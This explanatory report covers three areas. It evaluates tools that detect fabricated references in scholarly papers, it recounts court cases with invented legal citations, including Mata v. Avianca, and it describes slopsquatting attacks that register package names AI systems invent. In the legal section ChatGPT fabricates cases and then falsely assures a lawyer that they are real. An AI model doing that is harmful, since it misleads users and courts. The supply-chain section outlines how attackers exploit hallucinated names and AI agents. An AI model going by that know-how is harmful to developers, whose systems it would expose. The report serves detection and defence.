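Kim and colleagues also developed a checker of their own, bibtex-updater, which goes through the usual steps:

1. It reads the title, authors, venue, year and DOI. Its input is BibTeX, a format that already separates these fields, whereas a tool that starts from a PDF has to find them in the text.
2. It looks for obvious faults, such as a year in the future or a DOI that doesn't exist.
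3. It searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and DBLP (an index of computer science papers) for the title and first author. Other tools also search OpenAlex.
4. It scores each record it finds for similarity to the reference and keeps the best one.
5. It compares that record with the reference field by field and reports any mismatch.

The score in step 4 is

```
score = 0.7 × title similarity + 0.3 × author similarity
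```

The tool sorts the words in each title alphabetically and measures how similar the resulting strings are, so word order makes no difference. It calculates author similarity by dividing the number of names that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one.

Take *Do language models know when they're hallucinating references?*, a real paper by Agrawal, Suzgun, Mackey and Kalai. Suppose a chatbot credits it to Kalai, Nachum and Vempala, who also write about hallucination. The titles match exactly, so title similarity is 1. Only Kalai is on both lists, which contain six different names between them, so author similarity is 1/6:

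```
score = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.75
```

A correct reference can score lower than this. If a reference gives the exact title of an eight-author paper but lists only the first author and "et al.", a tool that doesn't recognise the abbreviation will compute an author similarity of 1/8 and a score of about 0.74. No threshold can then accept the correct reference and reject the false one.

bibtex-updater uses the score only to choose a record, and the comparison in step 5 should then reveal the wrong authors. A simpler tool that accepts any reference whose title is at least 85% similar to a real one would pass the chatbot's version, because its title is perfect.

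### Fourteen kinds of false reference

The benchmark contains 1,036 real references and 1,490 false ones. Nearly all the real ones are to papers from five major AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the false ones by altering real references according to fixed rules. They had language models write others, composed some by hand to evade detection, and took 108 from published papers.

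The table shows how often two tools wrongly accepted the 11 main kinds. GPT-5.1 worked from memory, without searching.

| Kind of false reference | GPT-5.1 accepted | bibtex-updater accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DOI that doesn't exist | 0% | 0% |
| Invented journal or conference | 0% | 56% |
| Placeholder authors, such as "John Doe" | 0% | 0% |
| Year in the future | 0% | 0% |
| Real authors, invented title | 11% | 0% |
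| Real paper, wrong venue | 15% | 55% |
| Real title, wrong authors | 55% | 2% |
| Preprint cited as a conference paper | 26% | 32% |
| Working DOI, false title and authors | 0% | 0% |
| Real title with one or two words changed | 42% | 12% |
| Wholly invented but realistic | 7% | 0% |

For the other three kinds, bibtex-updater accepted 0% of the references that merge details from several papers, 78% of those that drop the middle authors from a list, and 39% of those that give a preprint the wrong venue and year.

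Each kind has only a few dozen examples, so small differences mean little, but the two tools clearly have different weaknesses. GPT-5.1 has to recall a paper's exact authors and title, which a database lookup can settle. bibtex-updater is weak on venues, partly because the databases don't clearly separate a conference paper from its preprint. When it can't confirm a reference, it returns no firm verdict, which counts as acceptance in these figures.

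The benchmark's balanced mix of kinds of fabrication also affects the comparison. Overall, bibtex-updater accepted 18.0% of the false references and GPT-5.1 accepted 16.3%. Fabrications found in practice are less varied. Of 72 that Kim and colleagues took from earlier audits, 40 were wholly invented and three combined a real title with wrong authors. Reweighting the rates in the table to match those 72 gives about 4% for bibtex-updater and 11% for GPT-5.1, which reverses their order. The 72 are not a representative sample either, because an audit can't include fabrications that its own tools accepted.

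Testing bibtex-updater on references that ChatGPT had written revealed a weakness that the planted references had not. The researchers converted 341 journal references from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews and then checked every citation by hand. The tool caught all 139 invented articles but only three of the 12 real articles cited with the wrong authors. For the other nine, it found the right record by title but did not report the mismatch, so the reference to Kalai, Nachum and Vempala might pass after all.

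### Error rates

Kim and colleagues tested 12 general language models, a simple DOI lookup and several combinations of models and search tools. These are some of the results for the main public set of 606 false and 513 real references:

| Tool | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 78.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 16.1% |
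| GPT-5.1 | 16.3% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.9% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 3.3% | 47.8% |
| bibtex-updater | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0% | 3.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 catches most fabrications only because it rejects most references of any kind. Small models are even worse, with four Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters labeling more than 95% of all the references false.

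The language models' error rates are also unstable. On a sample of 150 references, shorter instructions cut GPT-5.1's false rejections from 58% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly rejected 7.2% of real references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, with the same model name, prompt and test set. An editor may therefore see a quite different error rate from the published one.

bibtex-updater's results are probably flattering, because its developers designed the benchmark at the same time. They also admitted a real reference only if they could find its title in at least two databases, which favours a tool that searches databases. If its undecided cases count as rejections instead, its false acceptance rate falls to 1.3% but its false rejection rate rises to 14.0%.

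In the last row of the table, bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could search. Any reference still unresolved counted as false. The combination made fewer errors of both kinds than either part alone, though it also has bibtex-updater's advantage on this benchmark.

### Why searching can add false alarms

Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more fabrications but did nothing to reduce its false rejections. According to Kim and colleagues, models tend to reject a reference as soon as one database returns nothing. To test how much this matters, they searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every title, counted anything at least 85% similar as a match, and applied three rules to the same results:

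| Reject the reference if | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three lacks the title | 16.5% | 72.9% |
| Fewer than half have it | 58.3% | 20.1% |
| All three lack it | 74.9% | 4.9% |

Most real papers are missing from at least one of these databases, so the first rule rejects nearly three-quarters of them. The last rule avoids that but accepts three-quarters of the false references, many of which have a real title. Tools therefore need to compare fields other than the title too.

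A search can also fail without showing that anything is missing. In one run of bibtex-updater, 53.7% of references had at least one lookup that never finished. With proper access keys and slower requests, the share fell to 10.0%. HaRC, another checker, searches Google Scholar, which blocks it. At one setting, it had not finished checking a single reference after 150 seconds. At another, it finished within seconds and returned a success code but no verdict. Any software that treated that code as a pass would accept every reference.

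### Which real references the tools reject

False rejections affect some authors more than others. On average, 18 checkers wrongly rejected 44% of references to real papers from the conference ICML, 36% from ICLR and 32% from NeurIPS, but only 13% from AAAI and 9% from CVPR. This is probably because all the references to AAAI and CVPR papers had a DOI, while none of those to papers from the other three conferences did.

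The checkers wrongly reject new papers most often. GPT-5.1's false rejection rate rose from 41.1% on the main set to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025, most of which appeared after its training data ended. Of the 18 checkers, 15 rejected all 35 real preprints from February 2026. On a separate set of biomedical papers from 2026, the stated reason for 89% of the language models' false rejections was the date, for example that 2026 was in the future.

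Some models do better on new papers. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly rejected about 7% of references in both the older and newer sets. Memory could explain part of this, because a model with more recent training data may have seen the papers. But Opus accepted 84% of the real papers whose authors it could not name, so memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### The 939 phantom references

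A checker that wrongly rejects many real references can produce alarming results. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) automatically checked 5,514 references from 50 AI survey papers and classed 939, or 17.0%, as "phantoms" that matched no real work. İlter described this as a stable level of decay in the literature and suggested that the true rate was probably higher.

Most of these were real papers whose citation text had been corrupted. İlter classed only 48 of the 939 (0.87% of the 5,514 references) as pure hallucinations. Even those 48 are uncertain, because the software couldn't distinguish an invented paper from a real one that the databases don't list.

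Most of the false alarms arose when the software tried to match titles. It extracted references from PDFs, searched for their titles, and calculated

```
similarity = 100 × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer string)
```

A score of 85 or more meant "valid", 50 to 85 "sloppy", and below 50 "phantom". Extra text lowers the score sharply. Suppose the software extracts a 40-character title along with 80 characters of authors and page numbers. Removing the extra text takes 80 edits, so the score is 100 × (1 − 80/120), or 33, even though the title matches exactly. The paper attributed 737 of the phantoms to corrupted text of some kind, and their average score was 36.8.

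Another 154 had a DOI that returned 404. In at least 29 of these, the software had cut off an arXiv DOI after `10.48550/ar` and looked up the incomplete string.

The phantom rate hardly changed between September 2024 and January 2026, which also suggests a problem with the method. The paper interpreted this as a balance between AI-assisted writing and reviewers' limited capacity, but a constant fault in the software would produce the same trend, and the larger audits found fabrication rising steeply over that period.

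The software rated a reference valid, with a similarity of 100%, whenever its DOI returned HTTP 200, and did not compare the reference with the document behind the DOI. It would therefore also have accepted any fabricated reference with a working but unrelated DOI, like those that Linardon and colleagues found. bibtex-updater compares the fields even when a DOI works, and it caught every planted reference of this kind.

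The paper also used the 17% rate to model how errors spread. It assumed that 17% of good citations would go bad with each generation of survey papers, so half would be bad after 3.7 generations. If only the 48 likely inventions count, the rate is 0.87% and the same formula gives about 79 generations.

Kim and colleagues found a smaller mistake of this kind when they audited their own benchmark's answer key, which labelled 52 real papers as false. They then asked three language models to judge these papers, along with 80 fabrications from real incidents. The majority verdict was right for 97.5% of the fabrications but only 32.7% of the real papers, so using the models to check the answer key would have left most of the mistakes in place.

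### CiteAudit and other checkers

CiteAudit, another benchmark, tests language models and commercial checkers on references that people have validated. The Decoder reports that commercial models such as GPT-5.2 caught many of the fabricated references but also rejected nearly half of the genuine ones. GPT-5.1 rejected a similar share of genuine references in HALLMARK, 41%, so the high rate is unlikely to be specific to one test set.

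Janse van Rensburg (2025) tested an AI agent that looks up every reference in Semantic Scholar, Google Scholar and Crossref. It verified an average of 91.7% of the references in published PLOS papers. Even the higher of the two large audits put the fabrication rate in PubMed Central at 0.27%, so most of the remaining 8.3% were probably real works that the agent couldn't confirm or that the authors had cited with errors.

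Many checkers have no comparable results. Kim and colleagues report that CheckIfExist, which searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, came without test data or accuracy figures. They could not run the same test on Amazon's RefChecker because it needs the text of the manuscript as well as its references.

### When fabrication is rare

Even a very accurate checker raises mostly false alarms if few references are fabricated. Take 100,000 references and the estimated arXiv rate of 0.39%, and suppose a tool catches every fabrication but wrongly flags 1% of real references:

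```
fabricated references:  100,000 × 0.0039 = 390
real references:        100,000 − 390 = 99,610
false alarms:           99,610 × 0.01 ≈ 996
all alarms:             390 + 996 = 1,386
share that are right:   390 / 1,386 ≈ 28%
```

An editor who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 115 hours to find the 390 fabrications. For at least half the alarms to be correct, the tool could flag no more than about 0.39% of real references.

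None of the tools in HALLMARK comes close to that. With their error rates from the main public set, the same 100,000 references would give:

| Tool | Fabrications caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 386 | 3,686 | 9.5% |
| bibtex-updater | 320 | 5,080 | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 186 | 4,981 | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 353 | 15,340 | 2.3% |
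| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 355 | 69,926 | 0.5% |

False alarms would far outnumber real ones in papers where fabrication is rare, but the share of correct alarms rises quickly as fabrication becomes more common. At the 1.91% rate estimated for SSRN, two-thirds of the hypothetical tool's alarms would be correct.

Warnings from sciwrite-lint, another checker, show the problem in practice: 60% of a sample were false.

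False alarms also add up within a single paper. If a tool wrongly flags 1% of real references, and its errors are independent, an honest paper with 50 references has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. At 5%, the chance is 92%. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against rejecting papers automatically. They recommend that a person review every flag and that authors see which databases the tool searched and what it found. They also recommend accepting a working DOI or a matching database record as enough to clear a real reference. ICLR used an automated checker in 2026 but rejected papers only after confirming the fabrications, and it reported a significant number of false alarms.

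### Real papers with wrong details

Conferences disagree about which errors a checker should report. In 2026, ICML told its area chairs to count a reference as hallucinated only if they could find no document with a similar title. By that rule, the reference to Kalai, Nachum and Vempala is inaccurate but not hallucinated. ICLR also counted references to real papers as hallucinated if the details were egregiously wrong.

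Which tool ranks first depends on whether errors in references to real papers count as fabrications. Four of HALLMARK's 14 kinds of faulty reference cite a real paper but give a wrong venue, an incomplete author list or a similar error. When the researchers counted these as fabrications, bibtex-updater combined with Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first among 20 configurations. When they counted any flag on such a reference as a false accusation, bibtex-updater alone came first because it flags fewer of them.

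### Whether the source supports the claim

These tests only cover a reference's details, so a reference can pass all of them and still be misleading. Suppose a medical review states that a drug halves deaths and cites a real trial that found no effect. The title, authors, journal and DOI are all correct, so bibtex-updater would find a matching record and accept the reference. A checker would have to compare the review's claim with the text of the trial to catch the error, and HALLMARK doesn't test whether tools can do this.

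## Court records of invented legal cases

Lawyers in the United States and other common-law countries support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and each citation tells the reader where to find the decision in print. This one comes from a 2023 court filing in New York:

```
Miller v. United Airlines, Inc., 174 F.3d 366, 371–72 (2d Cir. 1999)
```

It has five parts:

- **Miller v. United Airlines, Inc.** names the parties.
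- **174 F.3d** means volume 174 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, which prints decisions of US federal appeals courts.
- **366** is the page on which the decision begins.
- **371–72** are the pages that support the lawyer's point. Lawyers call this a pincite.
- **2d Cir. 1999** gives the court (the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit) and the year.

The volume and page in a citation are enough to locate a decision. The names, court and year also appear in the decision, so a reader can use them to check that the citation leads to the right case.

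ChatGPT invented this case, but volume 174 has a page 366, in the middle of a different decision. Reporters print decisions one after another, so almost any plausible page number belongs to some real case. In June 2023, Judge Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca*, traced false citations from the filing, and from a decision that ChatGPT had made up, to the real cases at the same places. Five of them were:

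| Invented case | Citation | Real decision at that place |
|---|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines | 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | J.D. v. Azar, from page 1291 (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
| Miller v. United Airlines | 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | Greenleaf v. Garlock, from page 352 (3d Cir. 1999) |
| Zaunbrecher v. Transocean | 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | Witt v. Metropolitan Life, from page 1269 (11th Cir. 2014) |
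| Holliday v. Atlantic Capital | 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | Gibbs v. Maxwell House, from page 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) |
| Petersen v. Iran Air | 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | United States v. ISS Marine Services, from page 121 (D.D.C. 2012) |

The year matches the volume in all five. Volumes come out in chronological order, so a model trained on many citations has probably learned which years go with which volumes. *Petersen* and *Holliday* are the hardest to catch, because each one cites the page where a real decision by the same court in the same year begins. Only the names are wrong, so a tool that looked up the volume and page without comparing the names would pass both.

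Two other citations combined parts of real ones, with the correct volume number but the wrong reporter and page. The Supreme Court's decision in *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is at 516 U.S. 217, but ChatGPT cited it as 516 F.3d 1237. It also cited *In re BDC 56* as 330 B.R. 466 instead of 330 F.3d 111.

The invented decisions also had docket numbers, which courts assign to each case. *Petersen* had a docket number, a reporter citation and a Lexis database number, each from a different real case. *Varghese* listed three real judges, one of whom sits on the Fifth Circuit instead of the Eleventh. This mismatch isn't a sure sign of fabrication, because the judge sometimes sits on the Eleventh Circuit as a visitor, as Elrod (2026) notes in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*.

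### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers had to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

Steven Schwartz, who did the research, usually worked in state courts, and his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. So he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. When its first answer contained no cases, Schwartz typed requests such as "show me more cases", and, as Castel puts it, "the chatbot complied by making them up." His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, 2023, without reading any of the decisions it cited.

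Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz had also looked for *Varghese* and not found it, though the order doesn't make clear whether he looked before or after the first filing. He testified that he thought a case he couldn't find might be unpublished or hard to get. A lookup can fail for innocent reasons, but his explanation didn't fit *Varghese*, which was cited to a reporter of published decisions.

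In April, the court ordered the lawyers to produce copies, and they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. *Varghese* began as a claim for one person's wrongful death and turned into another person's complaint about an overbooked flight.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and could be found in Westlaw, LexisNexis and the *Federal Reporter*. Those were the right places to look, but nothing in the order suggests that ChatGPT had searched them. Schwartz was checking the cases with the same system that had invented them, and in the tests with package and skill names, models varied widely in how accurately they judged their own inventions.

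It is unclear how much this answer misled Schwartz. In his first affidavit, he gave it as the reason he had trusted the cases. Twelve days later, he declared that he had already suspected the truth when he asked, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the changing accounts as evidence of bad faith.

The court imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge ChatGPT named as the author of a fake decision. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

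### Charlotin's database

The main record of later incidents is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025. Charlotin says it covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that he calls a judgment call, and doesn't attempt to cover all fake citations.

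Besides invented cases, the database includes false quotations, real decisions cited for something they don't say, and law that a later court has overturned. Many entries record only a warning, so an entry doesn't mean that the court punished anyone.

Willison (2025) noted 116 entries on May 25, 2025. Charlotin listed 979 by late January 2026 and 1,455 on May 17. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 on October 10, including 1,492 from the United States. Robert (2026) reported the newest count, 2,334, in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, published on November 23.

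The total is still growing, but more slowly. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mostly to better models and tools. The latest figures may rise as more decisions come to light, and judges may be writing less about a problem that is no longer new. Even so, the decline is a reason for some caution about earlier statements that the problem was getting worse, such as Elrod's in February.

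Most people who file such material in the United States have no lawyer. Vaquill downloaded the data in October and counted 885 entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the law firms in 114 American cases up to October 2025. Half were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn also describes the profession as dominated by small practices and did not compare these percentages with each group's share of all filings, so they don't show that lawyers in small firms make the mistake more often.

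Judges and prosecutors appear in these cases too. One entry from January 2026 names a judge in India as the user of AI. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer to an ordinary internet search, so someone can pick up a fabricated citation without opening a chatbot.

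Courts often have to infer that AI was responsible. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is the most common tool among the rest, but 30 to 40 entries list a product made for lawyers.

### Why the count is not a rate

A filing enters the database only if someone notices the problem, a court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. The database covers the United States well partly because court records are easier to obtain there, so the country's large share of cases doesn't show that its lawyers are more careless. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom, which reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

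Even lists of detected cases differ. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin's list had 1,058 American cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw, the two leading legal databases, with a warning about invented citations. The lists' criteria are not identical, but each list probably misses some decisions that another contains.

The number of filings written with AI is also uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study that found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. The result depends heavily on the method, since one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. AI drafting is also a much broader category than fabrication, because an AI-written complaint can cite only real cases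 or none at all.

Charlotin told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered". Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also says the recorded cases are a tiny share of American litigation, but that the undetected ones are the real danger. The database can't show how common those are. Measuring that would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings, including citations that nobody had challenged.

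### Research tools that retrieve real cases

Legal publishers sell AI tools that ground their answers in real decisions and statutes retrieved from databases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such tools on more than 200 legal questions and read the answers by hand. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of responses, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

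| Tool | Result |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% of answers accurate |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% accurate; hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two |
| Ask Practical Law AI | More than 60% of answers incomplete |

These rates count any answer that Magesh and colleagues found to contain a false statement or to wrongly claim that a source supported something, so they don't measure how often the tools invented cases. In one answer, Lexis+ AI relied on *Casey*, a real abortion decision that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lookup would pass that citation. Westlaw's tool, however, did invent a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules.

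Retrieval is difficult in law because the most similar text may come from the wrong state, the wrong period or a decision that is no longer valid. The model can also misread a relevant case.

Writers still quote the 17% to 33% range, but the products are now more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of how today's tools perform for lawyers. Newer evidence is less direct. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, but GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model either. The paper also mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the author of several filings admitted copying legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The case shows that such errors still reach courts, but it doesn't show how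 often the tool makes them.

A test published by the legal AI company Harvey suggests that the errors have changed. According to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, even the strongest models, though they cited real cases, sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or gave up points that their client didn't need to concede.

### What a citation lookup catches

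Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that offers a free citation lookup tool. The developer version compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million known citations and flags those it can't find. The website version takes the reader to the case at a given citation. For *Petersen*, that should be *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, so the reader has to notice that the names differ.

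Looking up a case won't catch a real decision cited for a proposition it doesn't support, and tools that check scholarly references have the same limitation. According to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, KeyCite, Westlaw's service for checking whether a decision is still good law, also misses this error.

This weakness matters more now that fabrication, according to Elrod, often takes the form of false quotations from real cases. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit listed 16 invented quotations in a single brief. The brief attributed 15 of them to court decisions and the other to the opponent's brief. To catch false quotations from decisions, someone has to open each decision and search for the quoted words.

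Software can do some of that reading, but not yet reliably. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, caught 84.4% and had an F1 score of 55.0%. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
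0.550 = 2 × precision × 0.844 / (precision + 0.844)
precision ≈ 0.41
```

About three in five of its alarms were therefore false, assuming both published figures were averaged the same way. It also needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt. According to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models that check citations tend to accept those that lead to the right case but the wrong page.

### Invented cases inside legal databases

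A judge who disciplines a lawyer for citing an invented case usually has to name the case, so its name enters legal databases as part of a genuine decision. Castel also attached the text of *Varghese* to his order, with a watermark warning against citing it.

UNC Law Library's article gives a first-hand account of how Westlaw and Lexis handled the fake decision that night. Both databases copied in its full text and added links to the citations inside it. Within a few days, they had replaced the text with a disclaimer and a picture of the decision.

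Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice at the top of any decision they have identified as discussing invented authorities. In its notice, Westlaw describes these as unverified citations that were probably generated by AI and are not attributable to the court. The invented names stay in the text, but without links. Both databases have sometimes mistakenly linked an invented case to the real one at the same volume and page, and Lexis is introducing a system to prevent this. Lexis also plans to label each suspect citation by type, for instance as a fictional name attached to a real but unrelated citation.

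A search for the full name *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* should therefore return *Mata* and *Fletcher*, the only other decision that cites the invented case, but no decision by that name. These results are less likely to mislead a reader than a citation-only entry in Google Scholar, which can look like a record of the work itself, but a tool that treats any search result as proof of existence would still wrongly accept the case. A looser search by name might also return *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, a real but unrelated case from 2008.

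The notices help only after someone has recognised that a case is invented. If a judge unknowingly relies on a fake case, the decision will carry no warning, and anyone who later searches for the case will find what appears to be a court's endorsement of it.

### Certification rules and sanctions

American lawyers already had a duty to check their sources. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law.

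Some jurisdictions want a more specific promise from filers. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's rules to require filings to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The State Bar of California and Texas have proposed similar requirements, according to *Commit or Abstain?*. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output, but declined to adopt it because it judged the existing rules sufficient.

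Courts also impose conditions on individuals. In January 2026, a federal court in Georgia ordered a lawyer to attach to every filing a sworn statement that he or she had personally checked all citations and quotations.

Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Where the database gave a dollar amount, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, though these figures include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that judges in New York's state courts have not imposed large fines on people without lawyers.

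There is little evidence on whether measures against fabricated citations work. Pfefferkorn observed in 2025 that the problem persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number rose each year, although some people had predicted that sanctions would deter such filings. But lawyers were also using AI more, so the number might have risen faster without the sanctions. The fall in these filings during 2026 is equally hard to interpret, because rules, publicity and better models all arrived together.

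None of these writers compares courts that require certification with courts that don't. Someone could use Florida's rule to make that comparison by sampling filings from before and after May 2026, both in Florida and in a state without such a rule.

Two cases give some reason to doubt that sworn statements keep invented material out of court filings. LoDuca signed the *Mata* filing under penalty of perjury without reading any of the cases in it. In June 2025, the lawyer in *Fletcher* submitted a sworn declaration in another case that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour. About three months later, she filed the brief with the invented quotations.

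A court can instead demand the decisions themselves. In January 2026, a federal court in Montana ordered a man without a lawyer to file a paper copy of every authority he cited. This makes the check harder to skip, but someone still has to examine the copies. The lawyers in *Mata* answered a similar order with text from ChatGPT. It was recognizable as fake because the excerpts were incomplete and self-contradictory.

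## Attacks on the software supply chain and trials of defences

When a developer tries to install a package that nobody has registered, the registry returns an error and the developer loses a few minutes, but if somebody has registered the name, the same command downloads whatever that person uploaded. The package's code then runs with the developer's access to files, passwords and company systems, either during installation or when a program first loads it. Security researchers call this an attack on the software supply chain, the outside packages and tools that go into a program.

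An existence check warns the developer about a fabricated package name only while the name is unregistered, when installation would fail anyway. Once an attacker registers the name, the check passes and falsely reassures the developer.

### Where the term came from

Bar Lanyado described the attack in 2023, two years before it got its current name. In April 2025, Andrew Nesbitt and Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, were discussing package registries' logs of failed requests, which record the missing packages people try to install. A registry could use these logs to decide which names to protect, but a leaked log would help attackers just as much. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting", and Nesbitt posted it on Mastodon. The name combines "slop", a word for low-quality AI output, with "typosquatting", the older practice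 of registering misspellings of popular packages.

### Demonstrations

In December 2023, Lanyado uploaded a harmless package under a name that chatbots kept inventing. By March 2024 it had more than 15,000 downloads. Mirrors (copies of a registry) and security scanners also download new packages automatically, so the count doesn't show how many people had followed a chatbot's advice. But the installation instructions for one of Alibaba's public research projects did include the package, and the security company Aikido comments that Alibaba was lucky Lanyado found the name before an attacker did.

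On January 14, 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, claimed the name `react-codeshift` on npm, where no such package had ever existed. By then, the name had spread without anyone planting it, and 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for AI agents to run the package. The name combines those of two real tools for rewriting code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the invented name in all 237 repositories to one commit that a developer made on October 17, 2025. The commit added 47 AI-written agent skills, apparently without human review, and at least two of them used the name. About 100 of the repositories are direct copies of the original project. One user had copied the skill into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. None of the 237 repositories belongs to a major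 project.

The new package had about 74 downloads on its first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes the first day mostly to mirrors and scanners and the rest to agents following the skills, since downloads of an unused name normally fall to zero. This is plausible, but there were only 12 later downloads and the statistics don't show who made them. Nobody was harmed, and the package is now a safe placeholder. An exact lookup will now find the name, even though the tool that the skills describe still doesn't exist.

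People make the same mistake without AI. In July 2025, Eriksen followed a real project's documentation and found that it named a package nobody had published (*npx Confusion*). npm's `npx` command asks for confirmation before it downloads a new package, but the prompt doesn't show whether the package is malware or a legitimate tool.

In July 2026, researchers demonstrated that an attacker could exploit invented names to run code through popular AI assistants. Kovacs (2026) describes this in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* as a way to infect machines at scale. The demonstration doesn't show that criminals have used the technique.

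### Evidence of real attacks

Confirming a slopsquatting attack requires showing that AI systems were already inventing the package name when an attacker registered it. Evidence that a victim installed the package on an AI's advice would strengthen the case. Most reported incidents lack one or the other.

The closest account is a second-hand report of a near miss at the software company Softjourn. Churchill (2026) reports in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* that a coding agent recommended an invented package to an engineer there, and that an attacker had already registered the name and uploaded malicious code. Softjourn requires staff to check every package an AI recommends by hand. The engineer's check of the package's history prevented the attack by showing that the source repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads.

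Aikido also describes a malicious npm package whose name was a shortened form of a real plugin's name. It says this may have been deliberate slopsquatting, but people also shorten names. Another possible case is the only later-registered package in Churilov's study that contained malware, though it is not known why the attacker chose its name.

A much larger campaign in August 2026 is weaker evidence than its publicity suggests. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reports that an attacker published more than 700 packages in 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware was tracking 788 packages, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counted 846. The packages downloaded programs that could take over Windows, Mac and Linux computers.

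Despite its headline, OpenSourceMalware says only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype found that many of them joined a few recurring words, which a simple script could do. Neither company reports that an AI system had suggested any of the names, so although the attack on npm did happen, its connection to AI hallucinations is a guess.

### Willison's objection

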